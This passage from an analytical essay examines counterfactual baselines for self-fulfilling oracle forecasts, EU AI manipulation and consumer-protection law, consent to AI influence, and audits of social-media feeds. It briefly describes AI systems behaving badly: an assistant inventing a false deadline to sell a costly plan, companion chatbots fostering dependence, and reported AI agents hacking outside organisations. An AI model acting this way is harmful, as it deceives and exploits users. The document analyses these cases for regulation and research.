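0.7 × (profit without a forecast) + 0.6 × (forecast)

The oracle learns to predict 6 for a company that would make 6 without a forecast. That prediction is correct if nobody reads it, but if people do, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

Armstrong and O'Rourke add the condition that when the system hides an answer, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle. Otherwise the first oracle will predict what happens when people read the second one's answer. Suppose investors who can't see the first forecast ask another oracle, which also says 6. The company then makes 7.8, so the first oracle should predict 7.8. To get the answer 6, the designers would have to hide both forecasts. An oracle available to the public today could hardly meet this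 condition, since anyone who can't see its answer can ask another AI.

Later designs keep the imagined world but change how the oracle uses it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle with two linked copies of the world and rewards it only for what happens in the copy where nobody reads the answer. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), answers are hidden only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so real users always receive them. The drawback is presumably that there are no real cases of hidden answers to check the model against.

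In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. Users could ask it what would happen if its answer had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it at once. They warn that the imagined situation must be consistent with the data used to train the system. If it contradicts the data, its probability is zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. Supposing that no AI system ever existed would contradict training data that include records of AI systems, whereas supposing that someone deletes the answer would not.

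Even an answer about the right imagined world may not be what people need. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who ask a question intend to read the answer, so the assumption that nobody reads it is false. An oracle could instead look for a forecast that is correct once people have read it. For the company, this is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But a question can have several such answers. In Heitzig's start-up example, forecasts of a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success would each be correct once read, so an oracle that picks one also sets the founder's chance of success.

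He proposes that the oracle report a range fixed by a mathematical rule, so it has nothing to choose. In simple cases, the range runs from what would happen without an answer to the self-fulfilling forecast that people would reach by asking repeatedly. For the company, the forecasts would go from 6 to 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5". This assumes that announcing a range never moves profits further than announcing some single value within it.

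In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe another approach, in which a system predicts what would follow from releasing each possible answer but is never rewarded in training for those consequences. If several forecasts would each come true once released, a separate program chooses among them using explicit, audited criteria. Their safety argument covers a single predictor, and they leave several interacting predictors to future work.

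Heitzig's range also depends on what other systems do, because it starts from the outcome when this oracle gives no answer. If investors would then turn to a second oracle that forecasts 6, the company makes 7.8 without the first oracle. The range becomes "7.8 to 10.5", which excludes the profit of 6 the company would make without any forecast.

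## Manipulation law and consent

The designer of an impact penalty can choose a baseline, but a court must use the comparison in the law. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative AI systems that lead someone to a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", but the Act doesn't define "otherwise".

The ban applies only if four conditions are all met. First, a company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Second, the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, leading her to make a decision she otherwise would not have made. Fourth, the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of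 the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The comparison with what the person would otherwise have decided was added after the original 2021 proposal, which covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, later changes broadened and partly clarified the ban, which applies even when nobody intends to manipulate.

In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the ban. They require a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm. The distortion need not have happened yet. A regulator can show that it is likely by using scientific knowledge and information about how the system affects people in real life. This makes the test much easier to apply, because average effects from experiments can count as evidence.

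Tappin points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify the baseline. It could be what a person would have decided with no AI, with another version of the same AI, or with other sources of information, and the choice can change the verdict on a system. Two passages in the guidelines suggest different baselines. One concerns decisions that people would not normally have made without the manipulative techniques. The other concerns distortions that would not have happened without "the interaction with the AI system" or the deceptive content, so its baseline could be no conversation with the AI at all. The Act's wording better fits the first baseline, because it requires that the impairment caused by the techniques lead to the decision.

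The guidelines are also fairly generous to companies. A chatbot that incidentally makes false statements may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if it is neither intended nor used for sensitive purposes such as health or elections. Companies are not responsible for outside factors that they could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as a user's depression over events in his private life. It is unclear whether other AI systems count as an outside factor, since a company can easily foresee that a user consults other assistants but rarely knows which ones.

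The law also leaves a gap for small influences that add up. The guidelines mention "the cumulative effects of multiple actions" when discussing the severity of harm, but an influence must be more than minor to count as a material distortion. Each of the twenty agents that shifted a woman's support for a tax by 0.1 would probably fall below that threshold, although together they shifted it by 2.

Tappin knew of no major enforcement case by mid-2026. In October 2026, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). If this investigation is the first test of the rules, courts have probably not yet had to choose a baseline for manipulation.

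A recent amendment doesn't help them choose one either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced in June that members had approved a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December. It depends on whether the person shown agreed, not on what anyone would otherwise have decided.

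### The average consumer

The comparison in Article 5(1)(a) closely follows the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU consumer law from 2005. Its general rule forbids a practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. The Directive defines such distortion as impairing consumers' ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make a purchase or other "transactional decision" they would not have made otherwise. The Directive covers only commercial practices, but it doesn't require significant harm. A false claim that a €90 vacuum cleaner is almost sold out could breach it while falling far short of the AI Act's threshold for harm.

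Courts apply the Directive to an "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Judges and regulators decide how such a person would typically react, with help from behavioural research. The European Commission explains that this is not a statistical test, so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of consumers changed their minds. In a 2024 case about the lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice added that an average consumer can have cognitive biases.

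Courts can apply a standard of this kind without an AI-free control group, because it is partly a view about how much care people should take. But the spread of AI may change that view. If most shoppers have an assistant, a court could expect the average consumer to ask it whether a product is really almost sold out, which would weaken her protection against sellers. A court could also accept that reasonable people now trust what assistants tell them, which would strengthen her protection against the assistants.

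Averages can also hide personalised manipulation. Suppose 15 in 100 people would normally buy a product. An assistant shows a false deadline only to the tenth of users it expects to panic, and 75 in 100 of those users buy. Across all users, purchases rise only from 15 to 21 in 100. Under the guidelines, regulators should therefore consider the average member of a targeted group, and may consider specific individuals when a system closely tailors its methods to each person.

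Consumer groups and industry disagree about whether to revise the standard. The European consumer organisation BEUC asks for an updated definition of the average consumer in its checklist *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) had objected that redefining it would "create vague standards". On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a law to replace the Directive. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the law would keep the Directive's substance, including the general rule, and add rules on manipulative and addictive design.

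*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. A companion chatbot that pleads with a user not to leave could then break the law even if she buys nothing. This would affect the comparison, because the relevant question would be whether she would otherwise have logged off.

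Article 10 of the proposal would forbid online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The word "otherwise" suggests that deception and manipulation are themselves ways of distorting behaviour, so courts might still ask what people would have done without them. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a blacklist of deceptive designs, which the Commission could extend. Courts would not need to ask that question about blacklisted designs, because these would be unfair in all circumstances. According to the article, Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the law would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

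It is less clear how the proposal would work when an AI agent does the shopping, because a seller could deceive the agent without the consumer seeing anything. Sibony and colleagues leave AI agents for later analysis. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users.

### One purchase, three comparisons

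Suppose a retired man asks assistant A what to do with €20,000 of savings. It recommends a plan with high fees and falsely adds that the offer ends at midnight. He buys the plan and loses €6,000. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of 100 men like him would buy the plan in different situations.

| Situation | Buyers | Effect of A by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A with the false deadline | 40 | |
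| No AI: he asks his bank, which earns commission on the plan | 45 | −5 |
| Assistant B, which uses the same false deadline | 40 | 0 |
| Assistant A without the false deadline | 15 | +25 |

Judging A against the bank or assistant B, as A's company would like, doesn't show what the false deadline did. Compared with the bank, A even appears to protect people from a bad product. But that result would change if the bank stopped earning commission, and the comparison with B would change if B's company stopped lying.

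Comparing A with a version of itself that leaves out the deadline is more workable. The company can randomly assign users to the two versions, or a regulator can test them on volunteers. No one has to give up AI, and it doesn't matter much which other systems people use, as long as both groups use them equally. The autocomplete experiments and the eight-week study of hidden instructions used much the same method.

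The result also says something about individual buyers. Without the deadline 15 men would have bought the plan, so at least 25 of the 40 buyers bought it because of the deadline:

(40 − 15) / 40 = 62.5%

The share of buyers who bought because of the deadline could be higher, because the deadline may also have put off some men who would otherwise have bought. A court could therefore find that a randomly chosen buyer more likely than not bought because of the deadline. The figure may not apply to a particular buyer if his situation differs from that of the men in the experiment.

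This comparison still depends on what else people see. If a shopping site shows the man the same false deadline an hour later, 38 in 100 might buy even after A drops it, and the measured effect of A's deadline would fall to 2 in 100. A regulator who wants to protect him would then have to forbid the deadline on both services, and could do so with a blacklist, without estimating the effect of either one.

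It also requires a technique that someone can remove. Removing a false deadline is simple, but removing flattery is harder because the assistant has to say something in its place. In one version of the *Science* experiment, the replacement was harsh criticism, which could explain part of the measured effect.

The test's largest omission is influence that both versions share. The man may believe the deadline only because he has let assistants handle his money for years. He would trust A's honest version just as much, so the comparison can't show how much of his behaviour comes from that reliance. The test is good at detecting specific tricks, but it would miss most of AI's overall effect on his judgement.

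### A real option to refuse

Another approach is to ask whether people agreed to a system's influence. The new ban on nudifier apps applies a consent test to images. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban's requirement that consent be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Most of these words come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

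The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, not influence on people, but personalised systems need such data. European courts and regulators have spent years working out what its standard of consent requires. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) states that people have not consented freely if they have no "genuine or free choice" or cannot refuse without detriment. Agreement alone is not enough, because a person with no other option would agree whether or not she wanted to. Judging her consent therefore also requires a baseline, which is what would have happened if she had refused.

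In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this standard to Meta. Germany's competition authority had forbidden the company to combine Facebook users' data with data about them from other websites and apps unless they consented. The Court held that users can validly consent even when a company is dominant, but that dominance matters because it can leave them without a free choice. Users must be able to refuse data uses that the service doesn't need without giving up the service entirely. The company must therefore offer them, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative".

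Meta then gave Europeans the choice of accepting personalised advertising or paying a monthly subscription. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded in an opinion on such "consent or pay" models that large platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if these are the only two options. It said platforms should consider adding a free version with less intrusive advertising, such as ads based on the page someone is reading. The board also said that people who refuse may suffer a detriment even if refusing costs them no money, for instance if they have to leave a network where their friends or professional contacts are.

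It is easy to imagine an equivalent alternative for advertising, because the same feed can show different ads, and fairly easy for a search engine that puts an AI summary above its links. But a tutoring program that adapts to a pupil's mistakes is a different service without its AI, and a companion chatbot can't exist without AI. People who refuse these services can only do something else, and what they do depends on what is still available.

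### Refusing AI at work, at school and in search

Employers seldom rely on consent, for good reason. In its 2020 guidelines, the data protection board doubts that workers can usually refuse their employer freely. Its example of valid consent is a film crew that wants to record part of an office, where employees who object get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day. An employee who objects to an AI assistant taking notes in every meeting has no such alternative, because if her colleagues keep using it, it either records her or leaves her out of the minutes.

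The law therefore often gives workers a right to be informed but not a right to refuse. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but not to ask for their agreement. Employers can also process workers' data on legal grounds other than consent, such as a legitimate interest. Workers may then object, although the employer can sometimes override the objection.

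In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå because a school had used facial recognition to take attendance in a class of 22 pupils. The families had consented, but the authority considered their consent invalid because pupils depend on the school. The school could easily have taken attendance another way, but a pupil who refuses AI would need a different teacher if theirs uses it to plan lessons, set exercises and mark essays.

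Search engines and software give individuals more choice, though companies differ in what they allow. When Google introduced AI summaries to US search results in 2024, it added a "Web" filter that shows only links, but users had to select it for each search and had no setting to turn the summaries off. The search engine DuckDuckGo lets users turn off its AI answers. In February 2026, Mozilla gave its Firefox browser a single switch that blocks all its AI features, including future ones.

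An option to refuse is of little use if people don't know about it. In October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft over how it added its assistant Copilot to household subscriptions for programs such as Word. The regulator alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. Customers could also keep the old plan at the old price, but they saw that option only after they had started to cancel.

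Even a perfect off switch would remove only one system's direct influence on a person, who would still be affected indirectly by other people's use of AI. Nobody can ask a woman to consent to what her newspaper's reporters learn from the AI they use, even though a website can ask her to consent to its own.

### Offers, threats and expectations

Suppose a bank tells its customers they can use its AI adviser for free or pay €15 a month to talk to a person. This could be an offer of an extra service or a threat to take one away. Philosophers usually distinguish the two with a baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it only adds an option.

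In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested using the normal or morally expected course of events as the baseline for telling threats from offers. In one example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, the one the person prefers should count. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the slave owner is making a threat. Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), used what people are morally owed as the baseline throughout.

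The bank's proposal comes out as follows:

| Baseline | While free human advice is normal | Once AI advice is normal |
|---|---|---|
| What customers expect | Threat | Offer |
| What the bank owes, if it owes free human advice | Threat | Threat |
| What the bank owes, if it does not | Offer | Offer |

The bank's terms are the same in both columns. If the baseline is what customers expect, a threat can become an offer merely because AI has become common, and banks that make human advice rare also make it easier to charge for. This doesn't happen if the baseline is what customers are owed. Nozick's rule uses both baselines. Customers prefer free human advice, so the bank is making a threat as long as such advice is either normal or owed. Once AI advice becomes normal, his verdict depends only on whether free human advice is owed.

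Consent to AI is therefore better judged against what people are owed, but people disagree about what that is. A customer with dementia may have a strong claim to human help, while someone who wants a friendly chat about exchange rates probably doesn't. Courts can settle some of these disagreements. When the Court of Justice required Meta to offer an equivalent alternative, it in effect decided what users were owed, without asking what most platforms offered.

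The spread of AI still matters on Wertheimer's account, because he thought a threat coerces someone only if she has no reasonable alternative to giving in. A customer whose bank starts charging for human advice can move to a bank that doesn't, but she loses that alternative once every bank charges.

Often there is no proposal to judge. A student may use an assistant for her essays because all her classmates do, although nobody has asked or threatened her. By either baseline she uses it voluntarily. But this doesn't mean she approves of a university where everyone uses one. Similarly, TikTok users wanted money to quit on their own but would have paid for everybody to quit. Individual consent is at most evidence about the single-system effect, and it is very little evidence of whether people welcome the total effect.

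### Consent from someone the system has changed

A person can be free to refuse and still agree only because of how the system has already changed them. Suppose a man has confided in a companion chatbot since he was 12, and when he turns 18 the company asks whether he wants to continue. He can leave without penalty, and he has several human friends. He says yes because the chatbot has led him to prefer conversations without disagreement.

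His consent meets the usual conditions, and rejecting it merely because the chatbot shaped his preference would be too strict, since parents and teachers also shape the preferences people later use to judge them. But his "yes" can't be evidence that the earlier influence was acceptable, because the same influence could have produced it. There are three obvious remedies, which differ in when he is asked.

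With advance consent, people decide what changes they want before a system starts to influence them. Psychiatry has a precedent in the "Ulysses contract", in which a patient with bipolar disorder, while well, asks to be treated during a future episode even if she refuses at the time. Under *Recital 29* of the AI Act, the bans on manipulation should not affect lawful psychological treatment that meets medical standards, such as explicit consent.

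With later endorsement, people decide afterwards whether they are glad they were influenced. The examples of Bob and Diana, whose ratings are identical, show why neither this test nor asking for consent beforehand is enough by itself. Asking beforehand blocks both the conspiracy theories and the nudges to exercise, while asking afterwards approves both.

Advance consent can distinguish the two cases if it covers the change itself. When she is rested, Diana could tell her AI trainer to nudge her even if she complains, but Bob wouldn't ask for that. This works best for a specific aim that people understand in advance, such as exercising more or drinking less. It works poorly for open-ended learning, because someone who asks an assistant about rent control can't list beforehand the arguments that ought to convince her.

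Advance consent also shouldn't bind people too tightly. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. If Diana has changed her mind about exercise, the trainer should stop. But it may be unable to tell whether she has changed her mind or is just tired that evening. She could agree in advance that a refusal counts only once she has repeated it the next morning. That delay would be reasonable for a fitness app but unacceptable for an app that shares her medical records.

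Later endorsement is also a weak test because people often don't know what influenced them, as the autocomplete experiments showed. In the 1990s, the philosopher John Christman proposed a stricter condition. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. This is better than asking whether she likes the result, but whether she would have resisted is another counterfactual, and the process has already changed the person who has to judge it.

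Periodic review asks people at intervals whether they want to continue. The data protection board recommends renewing consent this way as good practice. If the company only asks "Do you still want this?", each answer comes from someone the system has influenced a little more than the last time. The review would be more useful if it showed the man what he said he wanted a year ago and what has changed since. He might have written that he hoped to become less shy, and find that he now sees his friends half as often. The assistant should not conduct the review, since it could influence the answer.

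He could also take a break before answering. In the two-week study of ChatGPT users, people who gave up AI became somewhat less lonely, which some of them might have wanted to know before deciding whether to continue. A break would give him recent experience of living without AI, though it wouldn't restore the person he was at twelve. It would be wrong to require a break from someone who relies on an AI to read text aloud or to remember her medication.

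Combining the three is probably best for adults. They write down an aim in advance, review it away from the system, and can withdraw at any time. Their endorsement afterwards then counts for more, because they can compare the result with the aim they wrote down. The system they are about to use can't have influenced that aim, but systems they used before may have.

Children who grow up with chatbots have no aims from before they used them, and their parents' consent can't show what the children would have wanted. The EU's proposed KIDS Act, published in September 2026, would therefore restrict the design of chatbots instead. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that companion chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". He asks how a provider could test for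 a harm that may only emerge over time. A short trial could compare two designs, but measuring the effects of years with either one would require children who grew up without it.

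## Audits of feeds and assistants

An audit checks what an AI system shows people or how it affects them. Researchers have audited recommendation feeds for longer than assistants and have tried many kinds of comparison. Several of these audits measure "amplification", which usually means the extra reach a feed's algorithm gives to some kind of post. To measure this, an auditor has to say how far the post would have spread otherwise.

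### Amplified compared with what?

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, advise lawmakers against using the word "amplification" because people use it in at least three ways. Some mean that a post reached more people than it would have under another design. Others mean only that the platform showed it, in which case a law against amplifying certain content is much the same as a ban on that content. A third group means that users saw something they hadn't asked for, but many people use a feed to find things they didn't know to ask for. Auditors who want to measure extra reach need the first meaning, and their result depends on which design they use as the baseline.

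Suppose tenants' groups wrote 12 of the last 100 posts in a woman's feed. With invented numbers, four possible baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Tenants' posts per 100 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from accounts she follows | 8 | +50% |
| All of this week's posts from accounts she follows | 10 | +20% |
| Random posts from the whole platform | 2 | +500% |
| Last year's version of the algorithm | 15 | −20% |

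The chronological feed in the first row is the most common choice. It still uses an algorithm, because "newest first" is a rule for choosing posts. It favours accounts that post often and offers no protection against spam. On Facebook, a designer would also have to decide whether to include posts from groups, or posts that friends have commented on. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new upload would be useless.

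Other researchers have used different baselines. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* uses a version of the baseline in the second row. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* compares the videos TikTok recommended to automated accounts with those expected from views, likes and shares alone. That baseline is hard to call neutral, because TikTok's earlier recommendations helped produce the views and likes.

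Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich (2023) argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the chronological feed has the same problem. As on X, people follow some accounts only because the algorithm once showed those accounts to them, and a platform's suggestions and search results also influence whom they follow. Lum and Lazovich illustrate this with a simulation of 100 users whose interests are drawn from the same distribution. An algorithm shows each user the posts closest to her interests, but gives a few favoured accounts an undeserved boost. Each time it shows her an account, she has a 5% chance of following it. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compare how often the favoured accounts appear in the algorithmic feed and in a chronological one.

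If a large boost begins only when the measurement starts, the favoured accounts appear about four times as often in the algorithmic feed as in the chronological one. If the same boost has existed all along, the measured amplification is zero, because users already follow the favoured accounts and the chronological feed shows them just as often. If the boost was strong in the past and is weak now, the favoured accounts appear less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. An auditor could then conclude that the algorithm treats these accounts unfairly, even though it still favours them.

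In *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani compare one algorithm with another instead of with a neutral baseline. They define "relative algorithmic amplification" as the difference in what people see under the two algorithms, with user behaviour held constant. An auditor must name both algorithms, say which posts count, and state the time period, since users in some experiments have taken three to six months to adapt. Holding behaviour constant is the hard part, because people post and click differently once an algorithm changes.

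Some audits need no baseline. For posts that are harmful in themselves, Lum and Lazovich suggest counting how many people see them. Wisniak and Belli (2024), in *Measuring and Understanding Amplification on Social Media Platforms*, want platforms to report which public figures get the most exposure relative to their number of followers. That is easy to calculate, but it again treats the number of followers as if the platform had not influenced it.

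### Twitter's one per cent

When Twitter began ranking its users' home timelines in 2016, it left out a random 1% of users worldwide, who continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. They were a holdout group, meaning users from whom a company withholds a feature so that they can serve as a comparison. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline. The holdout group had 11.6 million users and the sample had 46.5 million, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*.

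For any set of tweets, such as those by one party's politicians, they calculated

amplification = (share of ranked users who saw one) / (share of holdout users who saw one) − 1

If 10% of the holdout group and 20% of the ranked group saw such a tweet, the amplification is 100%. Between April and August 2020, amplification was 43% for Canada's Liberals and 167% for its Conservatives. In the United Kingdom, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party was amplified more than the main left-wing party in six of the seven countries studied, and in Germany the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate ones.

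However, Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between amplification and party when they looked at politicians individually. The two results are compatible because a party's amplification also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose a party has two politicians, and each reaches 10% of holdout users and 20% of ranked users, an amplification of 100%. If both politicians reach the same users within each group, the party's amplification is also 100%. But if they reach the same 10% of holdout users and entirely different 20% shares of ranked users, the party's reach rises from 10% to 40%, an amplification of 300%. An auditor therefore has to choose whether to measure amplification by politician or by party, as well as choosing a baseline.

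The holdout users' own timelines were unranked, but most of the people they followed had ranked timelines and retweeted what they saw there. Suppose a tweet would reach 10% of users if Twitter ranked nobody's timeline. Ranking raises this to 30% among users with ranked timelines, and their retweets raise it to 15% in the holdout group. The measured amplification is 30/15 − 1 = 100%, but compared with a Twitter without ranking it is 30/10 − 1 = 200%. Huszár and colleagues acknowledge this spillover and think their figures probably understate the true effect. The spillover could also have affected whom the holdout users chose to follow.

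Lum and Lazovich still call this experiment the best measurement of amplification on a real platform, and its random assignment and long duration are rare. It measured whose tweets gained reach from ranking when nearly everyone else's timeline was ranked, but not whether anyone's opinions changed.

A smaller audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, comes closer to that question because people rated the tweets. It found that tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than those in a chronological timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17. These are reactions to the tweets themselves, and they may not last.

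### Bots that copy real viewers

YouTube has no natural chronological feed, and people who like extreme videos may watch them whatever it recommends. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the recommender's influence from viewers' own preferences. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a large US panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts (bots) watched the person's first 60 videos in order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four.

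One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three each followed a fixed rule. One always took the top recommendation beside the current video, one took a random video from the same list, and one took a random video from the homepage. On average, these three watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and large for those who watched the most far-right content.

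In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching videos from a centrist's history. After about 30 of these, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar recommendations. Some remained on the homepage longer, especially if the bot had first watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30. This measures how quickly YouTube responds to someone whose tastes have already changed. Bots have no opinions, so the experiment can't show whether a real viewer's tastes would change.

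Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewers' preferences matter most and that recommendations, if anything, moderate what they watch. The experiment shows that someone who stops choosing and only follows recommendations will probably see less extreme videos, but it has no condition without a recommender. The real users found some of their videos through YouTube's recommendations, so the bot that copies their viewing also copies the recommender's past influence.

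This could even reverse the conclusion. Suppose the videos a man watches have an average partisanship of 20 on some scale. They would average 12 if he followed recommendations blindly, and 5 if YouTube had never recommended anything to him. The study would attribute 8 points (20 − 12) to his own preferences and report that recommendations moderate his viewing, although they have made it 15 points more partisan.

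Other evidence makes such a large effect less likely. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that followed real viewers for months and found no average increase in their viewing of radical videos. But YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, and the bots ran in 2023. Testing the older algorithm the same way would require rebuilding YouTube as it was then, which the researchers believe is impossible.

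### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, allowed a team of academics and its own employees to change the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers. Meta did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the text, and it could not block publication.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) gave people chronological feeds. Columbia Journalism Review put the sample at more than 20,000 Facebook users and about as many Instagram users. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023) showed people fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, 2026) removed posts from sources that had repeatedly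 published falsehoods. Each change lasted about three months.

| Change to the feed | What people saw | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | More political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook less uncivil content | No significant change |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 36% of views from such sources, against 54% in the control group | No measurable change on eight measures |
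| No posts from repeat offenders | About 70% less from such sources | No measurable change on ten measures |

These experiments show fairly precisely what happens when a platform changes one feature of a person's feed for a few months and leaves her friends' feeds alone. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. But some of the changes were small. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu notes that the last experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.

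The blogger tecunningham (2023) estimates how much these results could understate social media's effect on the whole country. After about six weeks, three of the experiments had changed people's hostility towards the other party by less than 0.03 standard deviations. The total effect could be 10 or 20 times larger, or as much as 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, because social media has existed for years and also affects people through their friends and family. Hostility between the parties rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, so the experiments don't rule out a large contribution from social media. tecunningham still doubts that the contribution was large, because hostility was already rising before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

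All these experiments also changed the feeds of existing users, so they may have missed lasting influence, as switching off X's algorithm did.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) began a dispute over the control group in the chronological-feed experiment. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the control group did not have Facebook's usual feed for the whole period. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% while these changes were in effect.

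Guess and colleagues reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, equivalent to 59.1 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment and had not affected the chronological feed, the usual algorithm would have shown 59.1 / 0.76 ≈ 78 such posts, a reduction of only 22%. This is a rough illustration, because the changes covered only part of the experiment and the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently.

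The exact timing is also mostly secret. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes 12 of the 63 changes from a leaked congressional memo that he helped write. Meta withdrew some of them in late November or early December, while the experiment was still running, and restored them after the attack on the US Capitol in January.

Meta said it had been open with the researchers about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the team had not discussed them widely (Courthouse News, *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*). The original researchers stood by their conclusions. They replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time and had warned that another algorithm might give different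 results. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, told The Wall Street Journal that the paper needed no correction (quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*).

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's normal algorithm filters out untrustworthy content. It matters less for the finding about attitudes, since the emergency changes probably widened the gap in how much untrustworthy content the two groups saw, and their attitudes still didn't differ. But if Facebook's usual algorithm promotes more inflammatory posts than the emergency version did, switching away from it in a normal year might affect attitudes more.

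Bagchi and colleagues recommend that platforms disclose major changes to their algorithms. Without such a record, an auditor can randomize a control group and still not know which algorithm its members were using.

### Bans, outages and rollouts

Sometimes an event outside researchers' control introduces or removes a system, which lets them compare the people affected with others. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries during Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose there.

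The ban therefore shows only what happens in the first days after one popular assistant disappears. Many of these programmers evidently found a way to keep using AI, so we can't tell from the ban how much they depended on AI in general. Users of Parler, a social network popular with the American right, also found substitutes when it shut down. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research showing that they replaced its conspiracy theories with those on other sites.

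The advantage of outages over bans is that nobody can prepare for them. But they usually last only hours. An outage can show that people's work slows down without an assistant, but not what they would think about rent control if they had never used one.

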